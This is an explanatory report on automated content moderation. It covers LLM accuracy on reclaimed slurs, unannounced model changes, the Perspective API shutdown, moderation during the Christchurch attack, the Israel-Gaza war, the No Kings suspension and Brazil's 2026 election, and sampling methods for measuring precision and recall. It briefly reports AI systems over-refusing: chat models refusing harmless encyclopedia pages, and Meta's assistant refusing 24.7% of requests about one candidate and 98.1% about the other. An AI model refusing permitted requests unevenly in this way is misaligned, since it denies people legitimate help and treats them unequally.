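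F1 depends heavily on the cases in the library. It was 83.8% with 40,000 cases and 64.0% with only 1,000. F1 also fell, to 69.3%, when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, and to 69.5% when three-quarters of the cases had near-duplicates, which can outvote better matches.

### Cases that the written rule doesn't settle

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that moderation has never consisted only of applying written rules. Moderators discuss borderline cases, people appeal, and a community's norms change. A language model also follows its developer's instructions, which take priority over the platform's prompt. Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist people, partly because software can't take responsibility for a decision.

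This conclusion goes further than the argument supports. A company can answer for decisions that its software makes, and human reviewers also work from rules that somebody else wrote. The point about borderline cases is harder to answer, and reclaimed slurs are a good test. A platform could easily write a rule that lets people use a slur for their own group as a sign of pride or friendship. To apply that rule, a moderator needs to know who is speaking and to whom, and the post often doesn't reveal either.

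In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general-purpose language models and four systems built for moderation on 300 English posts. Each post contained one of three slurs, aimed at Black people, women and gay men. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The researchers measured the systems' agreement with these judgments using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa ranged from -0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. It was lowest for the slur against Black people, where the best system reached 0.04.

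About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems did better, and only when the prompt included definitions. WildGuard, a model built to check conversations with AI systems, flagged every reclaimed post.

The definitions raised F1 by 0.11 to 0.27 for four systems and lowered it for two. The outputs of the other two, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, didn't depend on the researchers' prompt. Some of the gain came from leniency. For ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, the average estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

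The test was harder on the models than on the people. The annotators had instructions to assume that the author belonged to the group. The original prompt didn't mention this but the version with definitions did, so some of the improvement may have come from that assumption. The models also saw only the post. A prompt like Meta's, with the account's biography and recent posts, would supply some of the missing context. Most of the models were small and about two years old, and 300 posts is a small sample.

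Chance and Chang recommend sending categories that depend on the speaker's identity to human reviewers. This is reasonable if the reviewers know the community and can see more than the post. The case for language models is stronger for other categories. Several models scored about 0.76 on the shopping rules in GMP without being trained on them, whereas people would have had to label posts before a classifier could start. But when a rule doesn't cover a new kind of case, people have to decide what the answer should be before any system can apply it.

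### When the supplier changes the model

When a platform uses another company's model, its moderation decisions may change even if its own staff change nothing. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system called AI Watchman to look for such changes. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model to repeat each page, and counted refusals as moderation. A new round started every two weeks. Each week they also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a service that flags harmful text.

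Average refusal rates in September 2025 were low, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the pages in English and 2.7% in Chinese, but about 31% of those on topics politically sensitive in China. The endpoint flagged 2.4% of the pages, mostly for violence, including pages about police dramas.

Some refusal rates changed abruptly. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. OpenAI had not announced any of these changes. The researchers mention the war in Gaza and a Texas bill on abortion pills as possible reasons but have no evidence of a link.

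These percentages come from very few pages. The rise to 20% on abortion was two pages, and language models can answer the same request differently each time. The researchers therefore repeated some requests 100 times with GPT-4.1. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular rounds, so a single run can mislead. The researchers conclude that refusals on abortion probably increased, but they have no 100-run results from before the change to compare, and the Israel result comes from single runs.

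Repeating an encyclopedia page is a different task from judging a post. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text. The moderation endpoint, the only system in the study built for moderation, changed only when OpenAI publicly updated it. The study is good evidence that chat models can change without notice, but weaker evidence of how much a platform's own decisions would change.

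*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) advises suppliers to number their model versions and announce updates consistently. It also advises people who run continuing benchmarks to keep a control set, a fixed group of texts that they rescore whenever they add a model. A platform can rescore such a set on a schedule. If the scores change, the cause must be the model or the software around it, because the texts, users and rules are the same. For a language model, scoring each text several times helps.

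### What to retest: the end of Perspective API

Websites that use Perspective API have until December 31, 2026, to replace it. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs the service, announced the deadline in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* and said it won't offer direct help with moving to another tool. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) name the *New York Times* and Vox Media among the publishers that built the API into their comment systems. At its peak, the API handled 500 million requests a day.

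Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing the updates or letting users stay on an older version. When researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A site with similar content and an unchanged threshold would have started removing far fewer comments.

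A new model's scores won't mean the same thing as the old model's, so each site has to choose its thresholds again. Jigsaw adjusted Perspective's scores using a dataset that was half toxic. If a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity in that dataset, it would mean about 22% at the German newspaper in the earlier study, where managers rejected 6.6% of comments. A new model's scores may also use a different scale and cluster differently. If it puts 3% of 1,000,000 posts between the two thresholds where the old model put 1%, reviewers will get 30,000 cases instead of 10,000, even if the new model ranks posts better.

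Sites also need to check which groups the errors affect. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Perspective was among the weaker systems in Chance and Chang's audit, but a site that switched to WildGuard could do even worse on reclaimed slurs. Two models with the same overall error rate can misjudge different people's posts, so the site needs enough labelled posts from each group and language to compare the models.

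Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its published documentation didn't mention. A replacement that processes whole comments may flag abuse beyond that point, and the extra removals could look like a fault.

The test that takes the least work is to run both models on the same posts while both are available. Where they reach the same decision, switching changes nothing. If they disagree on 3,000 of 1,000,000 posts, people can label those 3,000 and learn exactly how many wrongful removals and missed violations the switch would add or prevent. They won't learn the total number of errors, because both models can be wrong about the same post.

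Sites will not be able to get new scores from Perspective after December 31. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which will help researchers. But a site that wants to compare a new model with Perspective on its own comments needs to save Perspective's scores for those comments before the service closes.

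## What happens during attacks, wars and elections

A website that must replace its moderation model by a known date can test the new one first, whereas an attack or a war usually comes without warning and changes several things at once. An election has a date, but nobody knows in advance which claims will spread or which accounts will start behaving unusually.

People post far more as soon as such an event begins. In the three days after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, Meta removed or labelled as disturbing more than 795,000 pieces of content in Hebrew and Arabic, according to JURIST's *Meta announces measures to curb disinformation and violence amid renewed Israel-Hamas conflict* (2023). It removed content in those languages under its policy on dangerous organizations at seven times the rate of the previous two months. Meta set up a special operations center with Hebrew and Arabic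 speakers, but a company cannot hire and train reviewers fast enough to match a sevenfold increase within three days.

Much of the footage is also unlike anything in the training data, and the right decision can depend on who posts it and why. The same clip of a kidnapping is propaganda when the kidnappers post it but may be reporting when a journalist does. Mistakes also do more harm per hour. A protest group can probably manage without its Instagram account on most afternoons, but it needs the account during a protest.

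World events can affect even a platform's quarterly averages. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content rises from 0.15–0.16% of views on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, an increase of about a third, and from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15% on Instagram. Meta attributes both increases to "real world events", which is plausible because the figures for both platforms rose by the same amount. But prevalence can rise because people post more violence or because the software misses more of it, and the two can't be separated using these figures.

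Averages also hide short crises. If the whole increase on Facebook had come in one week out of 13, violent content would have made up about 0.8% of views that week, five times the usual share. Precision could likewise fall sharply in one country for a few days without much changing Meta's global average, which was about 91% on Facebook at the end of June.

### Christchurch, 2019

In March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings on Facebook Live. Within days, Facebook published its account of what went wrong in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, a post by one of its vice presidents (Rosen, 2019).

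Fewer than 200 people watched the 17-minute broadcast live, and none of them reported it. The first report arrived 12 minutes after the broadcast ended, and Facebook didn't treat it as urgent. Facebook prioritized reports about videos that were still live, but it prioritized reports about recently ended broadcasts only when the user reported a suicide, and this user had chosen a different reason. According to Sonderby's *Update on New Zealand* (2019), Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police. By then it had about 4,000 views.

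The video had not triggered Facebook's classifiers. According to Rosen, engineers need many thousands of examples to train a system to detect a type of video, and videos like this one were rare. Footage from shooting games, which people often broadcast live, made the problem harder. Facebook had millions of live broadcasts a day. If a detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000, reviewers would get 1,000 false alarms for every million broadcasts, and on almost any day there would be no real attack to find. Rosen worried that reviewers would miss a real attack among the game footage.

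After Facebook learned of the New Zealand shooting video, people kept uploading copies. In the first 24 hours it blocked more than 1.2 million copies during upload and removed about 300,000 that had already been posted. That is 1.5 million in total, or an average of about 17 a second. YouTube reported a peak of one attempted upload a second, according to The Atlantic's *Why The New Zealand Shooting Video Keeps Circulating* (2019), though the two companies may have counted differently.

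Facebook therefore blocked about 80% of the copies it found before anyone could see them. Recall can't be calculated from these figures, because they leave out the copies that Facebook never found. The 4,000 views count only the original video. Rosen doesn't give the views of the 300,000 copies that got through, which would be a better measure of the harm. The Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, later published screenshots of copies in *Broken Promises* and argued that Facebook's software had failed even though the company knew exactly which video to look for.

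The copies got through because they weren't exact. Facebook eventually identified more than 800 visually distinct versions. Some people altered the video to avoid detection, and many others changed it without meaning to when they re-recorded it or edited it for their own pages. Each version that was too different to match could spread until Facebook found it and added it to the matching bank. Facebook's engineers brought in an experimental tool that compared soundtracks, which caught some versions that no longer looked similar enough to match.

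Some people shared the video to condemn it, and television channels and news websites had also shown it. Facebook nevertheless banned every copy, including excerpts in news reports. The ban made matching much easier to use, because neither the software nor a reviewer had to determine why someone had posted the video. It also removed some reporting along with the propaganda.

Rosen's next steps included better matching, faster review for more kinds of report about live and recently live video, and more sharing of links between companies. Facebook also considered delaying live broadcasts, as television stations sometimes do, but rejected the idea. Rosen argued that with millions of broadcasts a day, a delay wouldn't solve the problem and would make users' reports arrive later. This is a fair point about a system that relies on viewers to report videos, although in this case no viewer did so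 during the broadcast.

Governments and technology companies later agreed in the Christchurch Call to respond quickly to terrorist content while respecting human rights. Those two aims conflicted in October 2023.

### Israel and Gaza, 2023

Hamas killed an estimated 1,200 people in its attack on October 7 and took about 240 hostages. Israel's military response had killed more than 18,000 people in Gaza by mid-December, according to United Nations figures based on data from Gaza's health ministry. Two decisions by the Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, describe how the company moderated posts about the war. The Board completed both in 12 days, using a fast procedure for the first time.

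Meta lowered the scores at which its classifiers removed content automatically. The Oversight Board lists four affected policies: violent and graphic content, hate speech, incitement to violence, and bullying and harassment. The change applied to content from Israel and Gaza in every language. Meta wanted to miss fewer violations while it had too few people to check everything, and it accepted that it would remove more harmless posts.

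Suppose the platform in the earlier two-threshold example lowers its removal threshold from 0.95 to 0.80. Posts with scores in between used to wait for a reviewer, but the software now removes them immediately. If there are 4,000 such posts, with an average score of 0.875, a calibrated system correctly removes 3,500 and wrongly removes 500. At 30 seconds a post, this saves reviewers about 33 hours, and the 3,500 violations no longer stay up until someone reviews them.

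In a war, however, the scores are unlikely to stay calibrated. People post more footage of real injuries to document them, and a classifier may give this footage the same scores as forbidden footage. If only 70% of the 4,000 posts break the rules, the platform wrongly removes 1,200 of them. Reviewers no longer see these posts, so the platform learns of a mistake only if someone appeals and a person handles the appeal.

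The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023) describes a case in which Meta's software removed a post and rejected the user's appeal without human review. In November, an Instagram user posted a video that appeared to show the aftermath of a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City, with dead and injured people, including children. The caption condemned the attack. After the software removed the video, the user appealed, but the software rejected the appeal because a classifier gave "a high confidence level" that the post broke the rules.

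After the Board chose the case, Meta reviewed the video again and restored it behind a warning screen. Meta could not tell whether the video showed internal organs, which its rules prohibited in videos from outside medical settings. It said that even if the video did show them, the post should have stayed up with a warning because the user was raising awareness.

But the written rule didn't provide for a warning screen in such cases. The exception appeared only in the policy's general explanation of its aims, and Meta told reviewers to apply its bans as written. The software also seemed unable to apply a warning screen on the basis of a caption. A human reviewer who followed the instructions might therefore have removed the video too, and keeping it up required someone with the authority to depart from the rule.

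The Board said the lower threshold may have contributed to the mistake. But the score was high enough for the system to dismiss the appeal automatically, so it might also have been above the old threshold. The case is stronger evidence of the danger of dismissing appeals automatically than of the danger of lowering thresholds.

The second decision, *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* (2023), concerns a video of a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her. Meta's rules prohibited footage showing victims at the moment of a designated terrorist attack, whatever the poster's reason. Meta put the video in a matching bank, and software automatically removed copies. One removed copy came from a Facebook user whose caption urged people to watch it to understand the horror of the attack.

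The Board agreed with the ban at first, because Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad were broadcasting hostage videos and there were fears that footage of executions would follow. But within a week, families were sharing such videos to campaign for the hostages' release, and the Israeli government and news organizations were using them to counter claims that the attacks hadn't happened. The woman's family used this video in its campaign. The reasons for sharing the video had changed within days, a case of concept drift, but every copy still matched the entry in the bank.

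Meta noticed the change but had trouble acting on it. Around October 20, it began to allow hostage videos shared for purposes such as condemnation or news reporting. At first it allowed them only from accounts in its "cross-check" program, which guarantees extra human review for selected users, because it wasn't sure it had enough reviewers to judge why everyone was sharing them. It extended the exception to all users on November 16, but only for new posts, and told the public on December 5.

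The Board accepted the idea of a gradual introduction but said Meta had taken too long. It also objected to Meta using cross-check, which the company had described as a way to prevent mistakes, to give some accounts more permissive rules. Meta's caution had some justification, since telling a condemnation from a celebration takes a person who understands the language. But it meant that for nearly four weeks, a family's ability to share a video might depend on whether Meta had put them on a list.

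Meta usually adds a "strike" to an account when it removes a post, and enough strikes can lead to a suspension. It limited the damage by withholding strikes for automatic removals based on these matching banks, so a wrongful removal didn't also endanger the user's account. The Board said this helped but wasn't enough to protect people's ability to share footage that raises awareness of possible human-rights abuses. Deleted footage may also be evidence of war crimes, and Meta kept removed content for only a year.

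The lower thresholds were supposed to be temporary, but on December 11, 65 days after the attack, Meta had still not raised them. The Board noted that circumstances had changed by November. The Al-Shifa video was not an attacker's broadcast, and journalists had limited access to Gaza, so footage from ordinary people was especially valuable. The Board also could not tell whether Meta had taken the exception for hostage videos from its crisis protocol, a plan for such events, or had improvised it.

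In its brief reply, *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023), Meta says that it removed the video in error, welcomes the decision and values both expression and safety. The Board had also objected to Meta keeping the restored video out of recommendations, but Meta only notes the disagreement and refers to its existing rules. It promises no further action because it had already restored the post and the Board had made no formal recommendations. The reply doesn't address the thresholds or the automatic rejection of appeals.

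Two posts can't show how often Meta made these mistakes. The Board chose them because they resembled many appeals from the region, but only Meta knew how many automatic removals it had made and how many a person would have reversed. The Board had already asked Meta to publish those numbers for each policy.

### The No Kings suspension, 2026

Some of the most disputed mistakes of autumn 2026 affected whole accounts, not individual posts. On October 17, No Kings, a coalition that organizes protests against President Trump, held events across the United States to encourage early voting in the midterm elections. At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account. The account returned after about 90 minutes, but the organizers couldn't post until after 5 p.m., according to Legum's *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (2026).

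That evening, Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone apologized and called the suspension an error. He wrote that accounts that post, share or comment "at very high frequencies" can trigger automated systems, and that this had happened to No Kings. The coalition replied that it had posted only a few times in the previous 24 hours.

The next day, Stone gave a different explanation. He said Meta's security systems had detected a tool using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to read profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, at about four times the earlier volume. If the trigger was reading rather than posting, that would explain how an account with few posts had set off the software, but Meta had stated its first explanation just as definitely. Legum also asked whether the Trump administration or its allies had contacted Meta about No Kings. Meta referred him to Stone's second post and didn't answer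 the question.

Nobody disputes that Meta wrongly suspended the account, but the only evidence for why it did so is Meta's own statement. The coalition also said it had received reports that posts about the protest and early voting were restricted or hard to find, and the campaign group Common Cause accused Meta of censorship, but neither claim has been established.

Legum places the suspension in a series of "errors" affecting Trump's critics, including Albanian groups protesting against a resort that Trump's son-in-law plans to build. The series is a good reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence of political bias by itself, because Meta's systems make a great many mistakes and the series includes only those that hurt one side. A fair test would compare how often similar accounts on both sides are wrongly suspended, and Meta has the data for it.

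If either of Stone's explanations is right, the failure resembles covariate shift. Software that flags sudden bursts of activity will flag them on the day of a national protest, when they are normal. A person who knew about the protest could have recognized this quickly if the software had referred the account for review before suspending it.

### Brazil's presidential election, 2026

Brazil's dispute lasted longer and produced more evidence because a court demanded it. On September 24, ten days before the first round of voting, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign asked Meta to restore, within six hours, the advertising account it had restricted (Luiz, 2026, *Meta restringe anúncios de Lula a 10 dias do 1º turno*).

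In October, the campaign complained to the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), accusing Meta of using biased algorithms and AI restrictions to favor Flávio Bolsonaro, Lula's opponent in the October 25 runoff. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, describes one example from the campaign's filings, in which Meta's automatic translation turned a comment calling Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" into one calling him "future president".

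On October 15, Judge Marco Aurélio Bellizze ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. A majority of the full court supported the order the next day, according to Richter's *TSE tem maioria para ordenar que Meta garanta isonomia a candidatos* (2026).

Meta denied any bias. It said it applied the same rules to all candidates and that the incidents had separate causes, including technical faults, anti-fraud measures and compliance with regulations. In *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil* (Savarese, 2026), the company said one fault had frozen view counts on Instagram videos in more than 100 countries without affecting who saw them, and another had disrupted an advertising tool for a day. Meta also said a loophole in how its AI assistant handled names and candidates' electoral numbers had stopped some users from making images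 of Lula, while they could still make images of Bolsonaro for another day.

Meta didn't explain why its software had recommended Bolsonaro's Instagram and WhatsApp channels when the court's rules prohibited such recommendations. The newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* reported that in leaked messages, Meta employees acknowledged restrictions on the Lula campaign's accounts, while engineers blamed system failures. If the messages are genuine, they support both the claim of unequal treatment and Meta's claim that it wasn't deliberate.

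Meta was missing violations at the same time. Researchers at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro found at least 1,613 irregular political ads on its platforms between July and September, with 171 million views. Brazilian law allows only candidates, parties and coalitions to buy election ads, so checking who was paying would have been more useful than moving a threshold, which would only have traded one kind of mistake for the other.

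The electoral prosecutor's office told the court that Meta had not fully complied with its orders, particularly the one to explain how its AI tool treated each candidate. It also argued that the errors differed between the candidates, which undermined Meta's claim that they were technical. On November 10, after Lula had won the runoff, the court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais for noncompliance, as Richter's *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições* (2026) reports. The findings below come from the ruling, TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026).

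| Issue | What the court found |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on the Lula campaign's ad account | They were wrong, and Meta reversed them |
| Promotion that the campaign bought but didn't receive | Meta made up for it |
| Reduced reach for election posts | Meta offered only general assurances of equal treatment |
| Meta's AI assistant | Before corrections, it refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% about the other |
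| Ads from people not allowed to buy them | Meta suspended them after the deadline, and about a fifth of the entries in its report were incomplete |
| Human review of automatic restrictions on campaigns' ad accounts | Meta only partly complied |
| Intent to favor a candidate | Not established |

Meta's own data on refusal rates show that the assistant didn't treat the candidates equally, but they don't show that anyone intended the difference. The prosecutors' second argument is weaker here, because technical errors can easily depend on the candidate. A filter that recognizes one politician's distinctive name but misses another's common first name would produce a large gap by accident. Meta could apply the same rules to everyone, as it said, and still make far more mistakes about one person.

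The court said that finding an intention to help one candidate would require strong proof, which its fast procedure, without technical experts, could not provide. Bolsonaro's campaign had also joined the case and complained of unfair treatment. The court fined Meta for complying with the orders late or only in part, and for giving it information in a foreign language, in aggregate figures or in general statements. Federal prosecutors filed a separate civil suit against Meta on October 21 over account blocks and restrictions.

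Five days before the runoff, Meta promised Brazil's electoral court that a person would check any automatic block or limit on a presidential campaign's ad account within two hours, according to Savarese's *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally* (2026). EconoTimes' *Meta Says It Adopted Court-Ordered Two-Hour Review for Brazil Campaign Ad Accounts* (2026) describes the two-hour review as court-ordered, and human review was among the 17 orders in the court's ruling.

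Meta's two-hour promise covered only the ad accounts of presidential campaigns. For them, two hours is much better than waiting days in the last week before an election. The promise didn't cover ordinary posts, other candidates or groups such as No Kings, at a time when Meta was replacing many of its reviewers with language models. A two-hour limit wouldn't have helped No Kings anyway, because Meta suspended its account at the height of the protests and restored it in 90 minutes.

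## How a fall in accuracy is detected

No Kings noticed its suspension at once, and Lula's campaign had lawyers who could take its complaint to court. Most people whose posts a platform wrongly removes have no such help, and when software misses a threat, often nobody tells the platform. A platform therefore needs people to check a sample of its software's decisions to find out whether the software is getting worse. Monitoring software can raise an alarm sooner and more cheaply, but only for some kinds of failure.

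### Checking a sample of removals

According to Meta's *Precision*, the company estimates precision by having reviewers relabel a sample of the posts it has acted against. Two reviewers may label the same post, and a third decides if they disagree. Meta reports the result as a range to allow for chance.

*Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) contains Meta's first published results for precision, the share of removals that were correct. It was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta reports that by the end of June 2026 precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so about one removal in 11 on Facebook was a mistake. Meta also said in 2025 that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. That figure is a poor guide to the software's accuracy because nearly all content is harmless and the software was unlikely to remove it.

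Suppose precision has been 91% and falls to 88%. The number of removals that reviewers must check to notice is roughly

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the old precision and p₁ the new one. The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching the fall. The answer is about 615. Among that many removals, reviewers would normally find about 55 mistakes, and the platform would raise the alarm at 68. At 30 seconds each, the check takes one person about five hours. This assumes that the platform knows its old precision exactly. If it has only a sample from the earlier period as well, it needs about 1,300 removals from each.

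The check takes only five hours, but it measures only average precision. Suppose precision falls from 91% to 60% in a country that accounts for 2% of removals. Global precision falls only to 90.4%, and a sample of 615 contains about 12 posts from that country. To check each of 20 policies in each of 30 languages equally well, a platform would need 600 samples, or about 369,000 labels. Even if precision had not changed anywhere, about 30 of the 600 samples would raise a false alarm.

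Short failures are also easy to miss. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals "during a very brief period", according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta doesn't say how long the period was, how many posts were affected or how it found the bug. If a bug like this lasted two days and exactly doubled the mistakes on a platform with 91% precision, there would be 18 wrongful removals for every 91 correct ones on those days, instead of 9, and precision would fall to about 83%. Precision over the whole quarter would still be 90.8%. A daily sample of about 110 removals would probably reveal the bug on its first day, but the drop would be too small to notice if the platform pooled the quarter's 10,000 or so labels into one figure.

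Engineers can find some faults even faster, including those caused by a supplier's unannounced changes, by rescoring a fixed set of test posts with known answers every hour. But the score doesn't change when new slang appears, because the test posts predate it. Nor does it change when someone adds a harmless image to a matching bank, unless a test post resembles that image.

Measured accuracy can also fall because of changes in how reviewers label posts. If reviewers mislabel 3% of posts in each direction, a true precision of 91% is measured as about 88.5%, and the platform may blame its software for its reviewers' mistakes. Meta has had a similar problem with its prevalence estimates. In late 2025, its estimate for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better training and new workflows for reviewers,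 which changed how they labelled the samples. It had given the same explanation for most of the increases in the previous quarter. This is plausible, but the published figures don't show how much of each increase was real. Meta could find out by having the newly trained reviewers relabel the earlier samples.

### Finding what the software missed

Recall is much harder to estimate, because reviewers also have to sample the posts left up, where violations are rare. In the baseline example, a random sample of 10,000 of those posts contains about two missed violations, and a sample of the same size contains about nine after the new slang arrives.

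If reviewers read 10,000 posts and find two violations, the true number on the platform could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 720, so recall could be anywhere from 71% to 99%. A sample of this size is still large enough to reveal a large fall in recall. If the platform raises the alarm at six violations, it has about an 88% chance of detecting the fall from 90% to 70% caused by the slang, and a false alarm is unlikely. Reading the 10,000 posts takes 83 hours. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would require reading about 143,000 posts, which would take nearly 1,200 hours.

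Platforms can avoid this work by publishing a figure that is easier to produce. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) gives a "proactive rate" of over 97%, which means the company found over 97% of the hate speech it removed before anyone reported it. Meta pointed out that this rate doesn't show what the company misses, and recommended prevalence instead. If the software misses 700 slang posts and nobody reports them, the proactive rate doesn't change.

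European law also leaves platforms room to choose a measure that hides a decline. The Digital Services Act requires them to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, object that the law doesn't define accuracy or say whose labels count as correct. A platform could therefore report accuracy in the ordinary sense, which shows a seemingly trivial fall from 99.96% to 99.89% when the new slang arrives in the example. They argue that the term should mean precision and recall, because wrongful removals interfere with free expression and missed violations can leave people exposed to discrimination.

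Wei and colleagues also explain how recall follows from prevalence:

recall = correct removals / (all posts × prevalence among all posts)

In the baseline example, that is 1,800 / (1,000,000 × 0.2%), or 90%. Meta's published prevalence can't be used in this formula because it counts views, not posts.

Stratified sampling can keep the cost of review down by having reviewers check a larger share of posts from groups where violations are more likely. Suppose 998,000 posts were left up, including 200 missed violations, and a classifier gave elevated scores to 20,000 posts that contain 160 of them. Reviewers label 5,000 posts from this group and 5,000 from the other 978,000. They would expect to find about 40 violations in the first sample, each counting as four in the estimate. They would usually find none in the second, but any they found would count as about 196. The resulting estimate is as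 precise as one from a random sample of more than 20,000 posts.

Meta uses stratified sampling for some policies. If violations were more common in Groups than in Feed, for example, it would sample more views from Groups, according to Meta's *Prevalence*. Even so, some violations are too rare to estimate, so Meta publishes only an upper limit, such as 0.04% of views. If reviewers find no violations in a simple random sample of 7,500 views, the 95% upper limit is about 0.04%. A kind of abuse could quadruple from 0.005% to 0.02% of views without exceeding that limit.

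Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, estimates prevalence every day with a more flexible method. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it gives each post a sampling weight:

w = C(s + ε)

Here C is the number of views the post received that day and s is its risk score from the moderation models. The small constant ε gives posts with very low scores some chance of selection. If p is a post's weight divided by the total of all the weights, and Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimated prevalence is

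Σ(CY/p) / Σ(C/p)

with both sums taken over the sample. Dividing by p gives less influence to posts that were more likely to enter the sample, which corrects for the deliberate imbalance. In three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

The estimate is unbiased even though the risk scores come from the same software whose accuracy is in doubt. When Dobi and colleagues ran a simulation in which the scores were much worse at separating violations from harmless posts, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, though its margin of error grew by 63%. Relying too heavily on the scores also widens the margin. When the researchers raised the scores to the fourth power, the margin became 2.9 times as wide, because a few low-scoring posts then represented a huge number of views.

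### When a model labels the sample

Pinterest can afford daily estimates of prevalence because a multimodal language model labels the samples at about 5% of the cost of human labelling. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, the platform can detect a weekly relative change in prevalence of 5% to 6.5%, such as a rise from 0.100% to 0.106%.

When violations are rare, however, even a very accurate labeller can badly distort the result. Let θ be the true prevalence, r the share of violations that the labeller catches, and f the share of harmless posts that it wrongly labels as violations. The measured prevalence is then

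m = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose the labeller catches 90% of violations and wrongly labels one harmless post in 1,000 as a violation. In the baseline example, 0.02% of the posts left up are violations, but the measured figure is 0.118%, about six times too high. After the new slang arrives, the true figure is 0.09% and the measured one is 0.181%. Missed violations are now 4.5 times as common, but the measured figure has risen by only about 53%.

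If the platform knows r and f, it can recover the true figure:

θ = (m − f) / (r − f)

Estimating r and f requires human labels. The false-positive rate f requires an especially large number of them, because a person who rechecks 1,000 harmless posts will find only about one mistake.

The calculation also assumes that the labeller interprets the new slang correctly. If it takes the words literally, as the moderation software did, and misses all 700 of the slang posts left up, the measured prevalence stays at 0.118% while recall falls from 90% to 70%. The correction can't help, because it uses the value of r from the last human check, which was 90%.

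This risk matters at Meta, which announced in March 2026 that it was using AI to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. In its report for the first half of 2026, Meta says that the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% of views, and credits language models it had deployed to close gaps in enforcement. Meta doesn't explain whether the models that remove posts are related to the ones that measure prevalence. If both miss the same nudity, some of the apparent improvement could be posts that were neither removed nor counted. There is no evidence that this happened, and the improvement may well be real. Having people label a random part of the same sample would help show whether it is.

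Human labels also contain errors. In one comparison, Meta found that its AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. At Pinterest, three people voting on each post scored about three points higher on F1 than one person, and three language models voting came within two points of the one person. For detecting a decline, though, a labeller whose errors are unrelated to the moderation software's can be more useful than a more accurate one that makes the same mistakes as the software.

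Pinterest keeps its labelling model separate from its enforcement models. People recheck a random part of the daily sample, and experts update the test set. When an alert fires, the model labels the sample again, and experts check the posts that most influence the estimate. A switch to a different labelling model could look like a change in users' behavior. In one policy area, the best and worst of the individual models that Dobi and colleagues compared differed by 18 percentage points in recall.

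### Reports and appeals

User reports don't require the platform to draw a sample, and they can reveal slang it doesn't know. But people report only what they see and object to, and some viewers seek out forbidden content and may not report it. Dobi and colleagues found that the prevalence of forbidden content at Pinterest correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. No users reported the Christchurch broadcast while it was live.

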